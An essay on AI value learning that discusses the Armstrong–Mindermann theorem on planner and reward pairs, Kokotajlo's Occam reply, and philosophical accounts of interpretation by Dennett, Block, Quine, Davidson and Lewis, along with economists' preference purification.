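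Their proof starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Call its complexity *K*. The program of length *K* outputs a planner *p* and a reward function *R*, and one more instruction, which applies *p* to *R*, gives the policy π. From π, a few further lines of code are enough to build each of the degenerate pairs:

- For the indifferent pair, write a planner that returns π whatever its input, and set every reward to zero.
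- For the greedy pair, write a reward function *R*_π(*s*, *a*) that equals 1 if *a* = π(*s*) and 0 otherwise. The planner *p*_g then picks the action with the largest reward in each state.
- For the contrary pair, use −*R*_π as the reward function and −*p*_g as the planner, where (−*p*)(*R*) means *p*(−*R*).

Let *c* be the length of the longest of these additions. Each degenerate pair then has a complexity of at most *K* + *c*, and since *K* is the minimum, each is within *c* of the simplest pair. The length *c* is only a few lines and doesn't depend on the person, whereas a program that reproduced everything a human would do in every situation would presumably be enormous.

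Reversing signs also causes trouble for the intended pair, the one that people would accept as a fair account of somebody's wants and failings. For any compatible pair,

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

so the reversed pair is compatible as well. The same few symbols turn either version into the other, so their complexities differ by at most *c*. Reversing the reluctant exerciser gives a person who dislikes exercise, takes the worse action when rested and takes the easier one when tired. A helper who believed this would put the television on every day of the week. Simplicity gives little or no reason to prefer the original.

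Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length barely penalizes the indifferent planner, which takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it runs the policy once for every available action, but it can avoid this if it can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

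However, a pair within *c* bits of the simplest can still be far less probable than the simplest. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each additional bit of program. If *c* is 100 bits, a pair that is *c* bits longer than the simplest is 2^100 times less probable. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that the intended pair is a few dozen bits shorter than the degenerate ones, which would make it far more probable than they are.

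### Is the intended pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the intended pair is not close to the simplest. They couldn't prove it, partly because nobody has exactly defined the intended pair. They thought such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. They offered three informal arguments instead of a proof.

One reason is that human irrationality is very complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The intended pair has to determine the exact size of this effect for each person and each product, not just a general tendency, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In effect, the pair assigns every state a number for how far the person's action falls short of the best one. That number is always zero for the indifferent and greedy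 pairs, and it is the same at every step for the contrary pair.

They next argue that the intended pair contains information that isn't in the policy. People disagree about which behaviour is irrational. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can affect how people assess their own values. A division of someone's behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore reflects the culture and history of whoever made it, and this information must make the program longer.

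Finally, people have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring what people want from their behaviour. Revealed preference, the best-known attempt in economics, assumes that people choose what they want, which makes every failure look deliberate. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record indicative but not a proof.

The NeurIPS submission turned the conjecture into a theorem by assuming that the intended pair carries a great deal of information beyond the policy. One reviewer called this a strong assumption that the draft did not justify, but found the later explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

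### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the degenerate pairs can be built from the policy with little extra code, but thought that all three arguments for the conjecture failed. The arguments do not rule out what he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. If so, the shortest program for a person's behaviour runs the intended planner on the intended reward function. A program for a degenerate pair also needs the policy, so it has to contain the intended pair, and the extra code makes it slightly longer. A search that began with the shortest programs would find the intended pair first.

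Kokotajlo agreed that the intended pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and what matters is whether there is a shorter way to generate that behaviour. He also agreed that the pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating a policy, since many programs produce the same behaviour and each has features that the behaviour doesn't reveal. As for the long record of failure, physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of nature either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

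Kokotajlo took the comparison with physics further. Physicists explain the history of the universe, *E*, by combining initial conditions with laws. One could instead suppose that the universe began as an empty void and the only law is "*E* happens", or that the initial conditions contain all of *E* and the laws do nothing. Both explanations fit every observation and are almost as short as the shortest one. He argued that if such constructions showed that simplicity can't identify what humans want, they would also show that it can't identify the laws of physics.

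Armstrong conceded that the conjecture had much weaker formal support than the result about degenerate pairs. He defended it with a more careful version of the argument from information. Anchoring is a bias, while paying more for chocolate that tastes better is not, but both appear in the policy only as patterns in what people pay. The intended pair generates the policy and also a complicated list of which patterns are biases and how large they are. He compared this to file compression. A file that unpacks into a photograph and a blank page can be smaller than one that unpacks into the same photograph and a detailed drawing, unless the drawing follows from the photograph.

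Kokotajlo answered that this begged the question, because on his hypothesis the drawing does follow from the photograph. Armstrong agreed that it might, but said somebody would have to show a simple way of getting from the policy to the biases. Nobody had found one, and he took that as evidence that there isn't one.

That evidence seems weak. The procedure "find the shortest program that generates this behaviour and see how it divides into planner and reward" is simple in the relevant sense, because it can be stated in a few lines. Nobody could carry it out, though, so the failure of philosophers and economists to find a usable method is little evidence of whether this one would give the right answer. Still, Kokotajlo's hypothesis has no positive evidence either, and it requires the shortest program for human behaviour to contain a planner and a reward function. Shah, who joined the discussion,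 said he would be astonished if people really had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity would not be enough. He expected a mature science of the mind to describe many components, and people to argue about which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

They also disagreed about reversed signs. Armstrong thought it was enough that simplicity can't distinguish the intended pair from its negative. Kokotajlo replied that one can add two cancelling changes to any theory in any science, and simplicity still seems to work. Armstrong answered that since simplicity works elsewhere, this problem must be different. I think the difference is in what people do with the answer.

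A physicist uses laws and initial conditions together, so changes to the two that cancel out never affect a prediction. A helper keeps only the reward function, discards the planner along with its flaws, and pursues the reward by better means. If the planner and the reward function both had their signs flipped, the flips no longer cancel once the planner is gone, and the helper works against the person.

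Shah similarly argued that the way an explanation divides into parts doesn't matter for predicting events or behaviour, but does matter for counterfactual questions, such as whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the explanation is an empty void plus the law "*E* happens", the answer is always that *E* would have happened anyway. Shah accepted that simplicity and accuracy alone probably wouldn't produce a division that answers such questions correctly, even in physics. If they did, he thought it would be because the universe runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. Physicists can also test whether the laws stay the same by setting up new conditions. The equivalent test on the reluctant exerciser would require changing the reward function while leaving the planner alone, which nobody can do.

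This exchange does not undermine the theorems, but the conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex remains unproved. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, an ideal search for short programs might find the intended pair, but it would still need a rule for choosing the sign. Armstrong granted that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but he expected slightly more elaborate pairs to replace them. He thought that by the time designers had excluded those too, they would have more or less written in the intended pair by hand.

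### How people read each other

People work out what others want all the time, and the others often confirm it, which looks like a counterexample to the theorem. For example, if a man is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, everyone concludes that he is angry and means to hurt somebody.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. People must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they can't have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong later suggested that evolution gave people one faculty for inferring what others want and another for predicting behaviour from it. Both vary little from person to person, so observers usually agree with each other and with the person they are observing, and the predictions succeed because the two faculties evolved together. This evolutionary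 account is a guess, but the reply doesn't depend on it, because agreement between observers who share assumptions doesn't show that behaviour alone reveals what someone wants.

Successful prediction doesn't show it either, since all four explanations of the tired evening predict equally well. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which people adopt to predict behaviour, from a stance they adopt to find out what someone wants so that they can help. A stance that works well for prediction needn't work well for finding out what someone wants.

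Looking inside the head doesn't avoid the problem, because we would still have to interpret what we found there. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and staying in with a hand that only four tens can beat. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he does hold them. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first need to know which parts of her brain stand for cards, for Bob and for winning. To find out in real life, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand and interpret that with the same shared assumptions as before.

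The assumptions are easy to use but hard to write down, and programmers often supply them without noticing. Armstrong's example is a program for detecting clickbait, meaning articles that people click on but don't want to read. The programmers collect examples and adjust the program until its classifications look right. Both steps rely on the programmers' own sense of what readers want, so the program works partly because of judgements that didn't come from the click data.

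Armstrong has no objection to this where people's judgements agree. He expects it to work less well across cultures, and worse still in situations unlike those in which the judgements developed, such as a future where people can alter their own minds. A powerful AI could create such situations, and the programmers' sense of what looks right would then be a poor guide.

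## Predicting people without beliefs and desires

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to models that already divide a person into a planner and a reward function. But a model trained only for accuracy might never make that division. Steiner's second premise is that any model expressive enough to learn human values can also predict people in a different way than people predict each other.

"As people do" could mean at least three things. A model might give the same outputs as a human observer, so that it predicts the man with the lottery ticket will buy one whenever a friend of his would predict it. It might also use the same intermediate concepts, representing what the man believes and wants on the way from the record to the prediction. Or it might copy the mechanism and go through the same mental steps as the friend. Matching the outputs is not enough for value learning, because a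 list of correct predictions doesn't specify what people want, though copying the mechanism may be more than is needed. In *Training human models is an unsolved problem* (2019), Steiner asked for models that use the same intermediate concepts.

### Three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies, or "stances," for predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance works from the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance ignores the make-up and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and say when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the observer has to return to the physical stance.

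An observer who takes the intentional stance toward something treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs, and then which desires, the agent ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to pursue those desires. Dennett assumes that people know the relevant truths they have had a chance to learn, so a false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from somebody they trust. For desires, he starts with a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort, entertainment and freedom from pain. A desire for something harmful also needs a special explanation.

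Observers who follow these rules start with the list of basic desires rather than inferring it from anyone's behaviour. The list is much like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must share. A model trained only for accuracy starts without the list and would learn it only if doing so improved its predictions.

Dennett also had to explain why the stance doesn't apply to everything. He suggested that the lectern in his lecture room might believe it stood at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there, which would explain why it never moved. He excluded the lectern because this story adds no predictive power. We already know the lectern will stay put, and we choose its beliefs and desires to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair is a more elaborate version of this, since it counts whatever a person does as what the person wants.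 With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often lets observers make predictions they have no other practical way of making.

### Atoms, stored conversations and habits

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined several machines that reproduce a person's behaviour by other means. He wanted to show that behaving intelligently is not enough for being intelligent, but his machines also bear on what a predictor has to contain.

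One of them starts from the position, velocity and charge of every elementary particle in a person's body, and calculates how the particles move as light and sound reach the senses. If it worked, it would predict everything the person did, even in circumstances nobody had met before. Somebody would first have to measure all those particles, and Block accepts that their interactions might still be too complex for any computer to handle. But equipment that can simulate an hour may also be able to simulate a decade, because the machine solves the same equations over and over.

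The machine describes only atoms, so no part of it represents the man's wants. Asking the simulated man what he wants, and working out his reply from the movement of his lips, is no better than asking the real man. The reply is one more piece of behaviour to interpret.

Another of Block's machines looks up its answers. Programmers list every typed conversation of an hour or less in which one party's remarks all make sense. To give that party a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it repeats the search with the whole conversation so far. Block argued that a similar table could control a robot in every situation, because a being's sense organs might distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a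 finite time.

The table would be enormous. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100. The number of possible conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500,

which is greater than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, so that those with the same opening share it, but this only postpones the explosion. Block replied that his argument requires the machine to be logically possible, not practical.

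The table contains Aunt Bertha's answer to every question about what she wants, so it records a good deal about her values, but no entry represents a want that explains the other entries. It therefore shows that a system can produce the right outputs without the intermediate concepts, but not that predictive training could lead to such a system. A table copied from real records would be right about past conversations but have no answers for new ones, so it would fail a test on new data. Block's programmers fill the gaps by imagining what Aunt Bertha would say, presumably by thinking about what she believes and wants.

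A statistical summary of habits takes almost no computation. For the man with the lottery ticket, it could be two lines long: he buys a ticket on Fridays, and he drives home without his seatbelt. It might be right for years, but it would be no use if the shop closed or the price of a ticket doubled, unless somebody had recorded how he or people like him reacted to such changes. It also contains no values. But predictive training could easily produce such a summary, unlike the other two predictors.

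### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick put a case like the particle simulation to Dennett as an objection. Suppose Martians were so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone, down to the ink marks that record the day's closing share prices. They would not need to think about beliefs and desires. Beliefs and desires might then be a convenience for observers who can't predict people from physics, rather than objective facts about people.

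Dennett answered that the Martians would miss something real. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he or another broker could have placed the order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that all these movements would amount to the same order, they have failed to see a pattern in the world.

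He then has a Martian compete with a human being. Mrs Gardner answers her telephone, repeats the news that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human, who hears only her side of the call, predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating such things as how the car will slow down to avoid a collision at an intersection five miles away, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

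Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if we send it dot by dot. If the dots form evenly spaced black bars with nine stray dots, we can instead send a short rule for the bars and the positions of the stray dots, at about ten bits each. On this account, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone finds it. If there are so many stray dots that listing them cancels the saving, there is no longer a pattern.

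Beliefs and desires seem to pass this test easily, which supports the existence claim in Steiner's old hope. If the pattern is there in people's behaviour, a model could represent it. The argument gives much less support to the claim that training for accuracy would select such a model. Dennett's story depends on the Martians' predictions always being perfect, so a training procedure that scored them on accuracy would have nothing to correct. They could discover the pattern by repeating their calculations with different finger movements and noticing that the market reacts the same way, but they don't need to do this to predict what will happen.

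A pattern can also be real without being the best one available. Kokotajlo's hypothesis was about the shortest program for a person's behaviour, but Dennett's test requires only that a description in terms of beliefs and desires be shorter than a complete list of the behaviour. Such a description could pass the test and still be much longer than another that nobody has thought of.

A pattern in behaviour also doesn't have to match a pattern in the brain. Some philosophers think that each belief corresponds to something like a sentence in the brain, written in a "language of thought". In 1981 Dennett expected a suitably loose version of this idea to prove correct, but he insisted that it was a separate hypothesis with much weaker support. Ten years later he stressed an alternative, in which very many small processes together produce the order we see in people's behaviour, although none of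 them has that order itself. If so, even a perfect copy of the mechanism in a person's brain might have no separate parts for the person's wants.

### Predictors with limited resources

Real brains and computers don't have the resources to predict people using particle physics or a table with 10^1500 entries. Dennett raised this objection when Block presented an early version of his argument in 1978. Dennett held that an intelligent system must also avoid searches in which each further step multiplies the resources required. If a predictor with limited resources needs something like beliefs and desires, then those limits might select the human way of seeing people, which accuracy alone cannot do.

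Predicting what a system will do without tracking all its parts can save a huge amount of computation. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Anyone can predict this world perfectly by applying the rule. Someone could also arrange the cells to work as a computer that plays chess. Following its game cell by cell would mean tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, but an observer who knew that the cells were playing chess could just look for a good move. Dennett thinks we save about as much computation when we predict people. We know that somebody will duck if we throw a brick at them, without tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

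*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) argues that even a scientist with no notion of minds would arrive at something like goals and beliefs. The imagined scientist studies a small blob that starts every trial at the same place on the floor. A ball rolls down a rugged slope and falls from one of two chutes, 10 cm apart. In over 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the chute the ball falls from within five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed. The scientist wants to predict which half of the floor the blob will be on after three seconds.

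She doesn't know how the blob works, so she can't calculate forwards from its mechanism. But she knows from the way the ball was released that it will come out of, say, the left chute, and she expects the blob to end up there. Even at top speed, the blob can cover only so much ground in the last two seconds, so it must already be on the left after three seconds. She has predicted what the blob will do from the outcome it will reach, which is close to ascribing a goal to it.

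Beliefs become relevant because causes act locally. A change in the blob's surroundings can't affect its movements until some effect of the change reaches it. Until then, the scientist should expect the movements that would have led to the usual outcome if nothing had changed. The Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with young children, has the same structure. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and a doll called Anne moves it to another box. When Sally returns, we expect her to go to the original box, because that would get her the marble if nobody had moved it. The imaginary world in which the marble is still where she left it plays the part of Sally's belief.

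This is a good argument that useful predictors will often contain something like beliefs and goals. But the blob's goal is just the place where it reliably ends up. A smoker who wants to quit reliably ends up with another cigarette, so the same method would identify smoking as the goal. Value learning needs a concept of wanting that allows people to fail regularly at what they want, and the scientist can predict the blob without one.

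She could also reason about people's goals without reasoning about their beliefs. McGregor and Chrisley describe a simpler kind of reasoning like this, which predicts that agents will do whatever achieves their goals in the world as it actually is. It predicts the wrong box for Sally, but it works whenever people know the relevant facts, and by Dennett's rule they usually do. If Ben the shopper picked up anchovies because he mistook them for tuna, a predictor who reasoned this way would conclude that he wanted anchovies.

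Many other predictors that need little computation lie between physics and folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, wants and moods. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If somebody typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program ranked "father" above "everybody" and printed a question about what else the father brought to mind. Its tricks fit into two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suggested that a modest store of conversations, combined with such tricks, might do as well as most people in a long test, since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

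The best shortcut for prediction depends on its purpose. Dennett compares two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same stream of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors. Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only 5% of the time but takes much more work. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. Dennett also borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt about two animals with limited brains. A bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, so it needs the concept of an individual insect. An anteater doesn't need that concept because it treats an area full of ants as a single supply of food.

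In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, Steiner places human values in a narrow zone of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. As he feared, a model with ample resources might describe people at a level below this zone, but one with very few might stop above it, at habits or group averages. Limited resources could lead a model to recover human values only if they fell between these extremes and beliefs and desires were the best concepts available with those resources. Computers and brains have very different resources, so the concepts that suit a brain may not suit a computer.

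One reader objected to Steiner that a model below the zone might still express human values well in its own terms, since different people's brains store concepts differently and a visitor to a foreign country can still learn what its people value. Steiner replied that the level of description affects what happens in new situations. With today's technology, wanting to be healthy and wanting one's organs to stay in a certain state lead to much the same choices. But someone who wanted health might one day be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to keep their organs as they were would refuse. He accepted that people also agree on everyday cases and then disagree about strange ones.

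Even so, nobody has found a general way of predicting people that works as well as the intentional stance with as little effort, and Dennett offered to bet against anyone who expected to find one soon. Folk psychology may be especially hard to avoid when predicting what people say, because they talk so much about beliefs and wants. A good general predictor with limited resources is therefore likely, but not certain, to have concepts of this sort. Whether accurate predictors must ever share a concept depends on formal conditions, and experiments are needed to find out which concepts trained models use.

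### Simulation or theory

Philosophers and psychologists dispute how people take the intentional stance, and how much of the human method an AI would have to copy depends on the answer. One view is that people rely on an implicit theory made up of generalisations such as "people look for things where they last saw them". McGregor and Chrisley describe folk psychology this way. The rival view is that people simulate one another. They imagine themselves in the other person's position, decide what they would do, and expect the other person to do the same.

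Both views can explain why young children find the Sally–Anne test difficult and tend to point to the box that now holds the marble. On the theory view, the children may not yet have the idea of a false belief. On the simulation view, they may be unable to set aside what they know themselves. (There is also a dispute about whether the wording of the question causes the difficulty.)

If people use a theory, an AI could learn the same theory and apply it with completely different machinery. Block imagines a robot whose head contains a tiny man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes how your mind works. When somebody asks the robot who your favourite philosopher is, the man deduces from the manual that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer. Block takes this as a reason to doubt that the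 robot thinks your thoughts. That doubt hardly matters for value learning, because the manual could still describe what you want.

If people predict others by simulating them, there may be no description of human wants for an AI to copy. An observer can imagine being a smoker by using their own capacity for craving and regret, without needing to describe either. To predict people the same way, an AI would need decision-making that resembles a human's, weaknesses included, and some way to keep the smoker's imagined wants separate from its own goals. Its designers would also find it harder to identify the smoker's wants, since these might exist only as a temporary state of the machinery the AI uses to simulate everyone.

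People may well predict others both by applying general rules and by imagining themselves in the same situation. Dennett asks why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college award degrees whenever it liked, and notes that anyone can come up with the reasons. Some of us might recall a general rule about institutions that are short of money, and others might imagine running a college that needs money to fix its roof. An AI that had learned only the general rules could miss what people learn by imagining themselves in the situation.

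## Whether one description of a person's beliefs and desires is the correct one

Even if predictive training produces a model that describes people in terms of beliefs and desires, the model may allow several descriptions of the same person. Perhaps only one is correct and the designers lack the evidence to identify it. Or perhaps a person's desires are not definite enough for one description to be correct, in which case no evidence will settle the matter and the designers will have to choose. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly by imagining someone who has to make sense of a stranger.

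### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of various things. The speaker says yes to every rabbit and no to an owl. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the animal. A second translator who thinks "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" will predict the same answers.

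A translator could test this by pointing at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need to know how to say "is the same as". If the phrase used means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker can say yes while talking about rabbit parts. Philosophers still disagree about whether a translator could defend any translation by reinterpreting other phrases in this way.

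The linguist Noam Chomsky thought translation was like any other subject in this respect. Several theories also fit any set of evidence about trees, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, according to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought that once we have chosen a theory of trees and everything else in nature, we have settled all the facts there are, and both translations of "gavagai" still fit them, so there is no fact left for the translator to discover.

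This argument relies on Quine's view that meaning involves nothing beyond observable behaviour. Critics find the conclusion unacceptable because it would also apply to our own language, so we wouldn't know what we mean by "rabbit". They could make the same objection about wants, since a smoker who wants to quit seems to know that she does, while an observer has to infer it.

Even if Quine was right that "gavagai" has no single correct translation, the choice makes little practical difference in his example, because both translators would hand over the same animal if the speaker asked for a gavagai. But acting on rival descriptions of a person's wants can mean doing different things.

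### Charity

Quine's student Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time. Suppose a woman says "Es regnet" when it is raining. The interpreter can infer that the words mean "it is raining" only by assuming that she has noticed the rain. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter treats the speaker as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires are broadly like other people's, and looks for the interpretation that makes the most sense of her. The interpreter sometimes ascribes a false belief to her because it makes her behaviour easier to understand.

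Charity can give the interpreter a reason to prefer one of two interpretations that predict equally well, but it doesn't always lead to a single answer. Suppose the woman often calls green things, such as emeralds, "blue". Either she uses "blue" to mean green and is right about emeralds, or she uses the word as everyone else does and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that no fact settles which interpretation is correct, and that the interpreter may adopt either and stick to it. He didn't think this made beliefs any less real, just as being able to measure temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius doesn't make temperature less real.

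The comparison works when one description converts into the other without loss. A heating engineer can follow instructions on either temperature scale and the room ends up equally warm. But if the woman asks for a ring with a blue stone, a jeweller who thinks she means green will sell her an emerald, while one who thinks she is wrong about the colour of emeralds might show her a sapphire. The two descriptions of the smoker don't convert into each other either. An AI would buy cigarettes if it accepted that the smoker likes smoking, but might hide them if it accepted that the smoker wants to quit and has a strong craving.

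### Lewis's principles

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more information, namely every physical fact about a man called Karl. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, and how each of these depends on the others. Lewis asked how, and how far, the physical facts determine Karl's desires, not how anyone could find out those desires in practice.

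Lewis answered that they do so through the principles of our common-sense theory of persons. A set of beliefs and desires counts as Karl's only if it roughly fits these principles. Lewis listed six and said he might have overlooked others.

| Principle | What it requires | What it adds to predictive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what we would in his place | An initial idea of what he is likely to want, based on what the interpreter wants |
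| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | A rule that links desires to behaviour |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to speak truly in his language and expects others to do the same | A reason to treat his words as evidence of his beliefs |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences | A preference for simplicity, applied to his language |
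| Manifestation | The sentences Karl could be made to utter normally express his beliefs | A presumption against beliefs that never show in his speech |
| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours | A check that the account of his mind agrees with the account of his language |

Under Lewis's version of charity, the interpreter should be able to trace Karl's desires and the interpreter's own back to roughly the same basic values. Karl can still differ from the interpreter, since he may have had misleading evidence or learned to like raw eel. Lewis anticipated the complaint that what Karl ought to want is only the interpreter's opinion, and answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

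Lewis's principles rule out some explanations that predictive accuracy cannot. One explanation of the person who exercises when rested and watches television when tired is that they always pick the worse action. Rationalization rules this out. It doesn't rule out the explanation that they are indifferent to everything, because every action would then tie for best. Charity rules that out, since hardly any interpreter is indifferent to everything. An AI that followed Lewis's principles would therefore be unlikely to conclude that a person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

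The smoker is a harder case because the principles conflict. Rationalization favours a desire for cigarettes, which would give the smoker a good reason for smoking so often. Charity favours a desire to be healthy, which most interpreters share. Lewis thought it hard to deny that in some cases no description fits all the principles perfectly and different ways of balancing them give different answers. One of his examples was a compulsive thief with confused desires, who closely resembles the smoker. So Lewis allowed for indeterminacy in just the cases where a helpful AI most needs to separate wants from errors. He also couldn't say how the Manifestation principle should apply to desires, though he suspected that some version did. Such a version might give some weight to the smoker's saying "I want to quit".

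Lewis refused to accept that two very different descriptions could both fit every principle perfectly. He wrote that if anyone proved they could, the proof would show only that some principles were still missing. He called this a credo, and it is hard to refute because any counterexample becomes a reason to look for another principle.

Somebody who says "green" might mean green until a certain future date and blue after it, and no behaviour before that date could show otherwise. David Lewis answered that the better interpretation is the one that refers to the more natural property, which is green. This would rule out many peculiar desires, but it doesn't help with the case of a smoker, since wanting a cigarette and wanting to quit are both natural.

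### Coherent preferences beneath the mistakes

Economists have met the same problem in experiments. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss one in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether the sellers' value is too high or the choosers' is too low.

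Many behavioural economists try to "purify" inconsistent preferences. They treat the inconsistency as a mistake and ask what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an "inner rational agent" with coherent preferences, whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. Mental processes produce rational choices as well as irrational ones, and those processes needn't contain a coherent set of preferences to uncover.

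They imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose that all this still doesn't settle which is better for him. He feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning if he follows it. If we insist that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner can make one up, but we would learn nothing from it about what Joe wanted all along.

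One method of purification closely resembles the division into planner and reward function. A physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The physician first fits prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, to the answers. The physician then removes these distortions from the model and uses what remains to choose the treatment. Predictive accuracy justifies fitting the model but not removing the distortions, because the model fits the patient's answers less well without them.

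Infante and colleagues test this method on a famous pair of choices, the Allais paradox. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain money in the first and go for the larger prize in the second. Write *u* for the value of a prize and let *u*(nothing) = 0. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the safer option is better in both cases exactly when

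0.11*u*($500,000) > 0.10*u*($2.5 million),

so nobody should switch. Prospect theory can account for the switch by giving extra weight to the step from a 99% chance to certainty, and the physician's method would remove that extra weight as an error.

It is not clear what the error is. People in these experiments have just read the probabilities, and somebody who reads that a chance is 1% believes it is 1%. Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for expected utility, made the inconsistent choices himself. After some thought he changed the second one and felt that he had corrected a mistake. Infante and colleagues see no reason to suppose that his thinking led him to the only correct answer.

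They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For example, a household makes a mistake if it buys the same electricity at a higher price, because everyone can agree which price is lower. They also don't object to the physician's calculation if the physician presents it as a way of fitting untidy data to a convenient model. They call this "regularisation", which here has nothing to do with training neural networks. The drawback is that the patient's "preferences" then partly reflect the physician's choice of model.

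The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended purification and denied that it needs an inner agent. His example is a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. It seems obvious that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, replied that even this example makes sense only if one assumes an inner rational agent.

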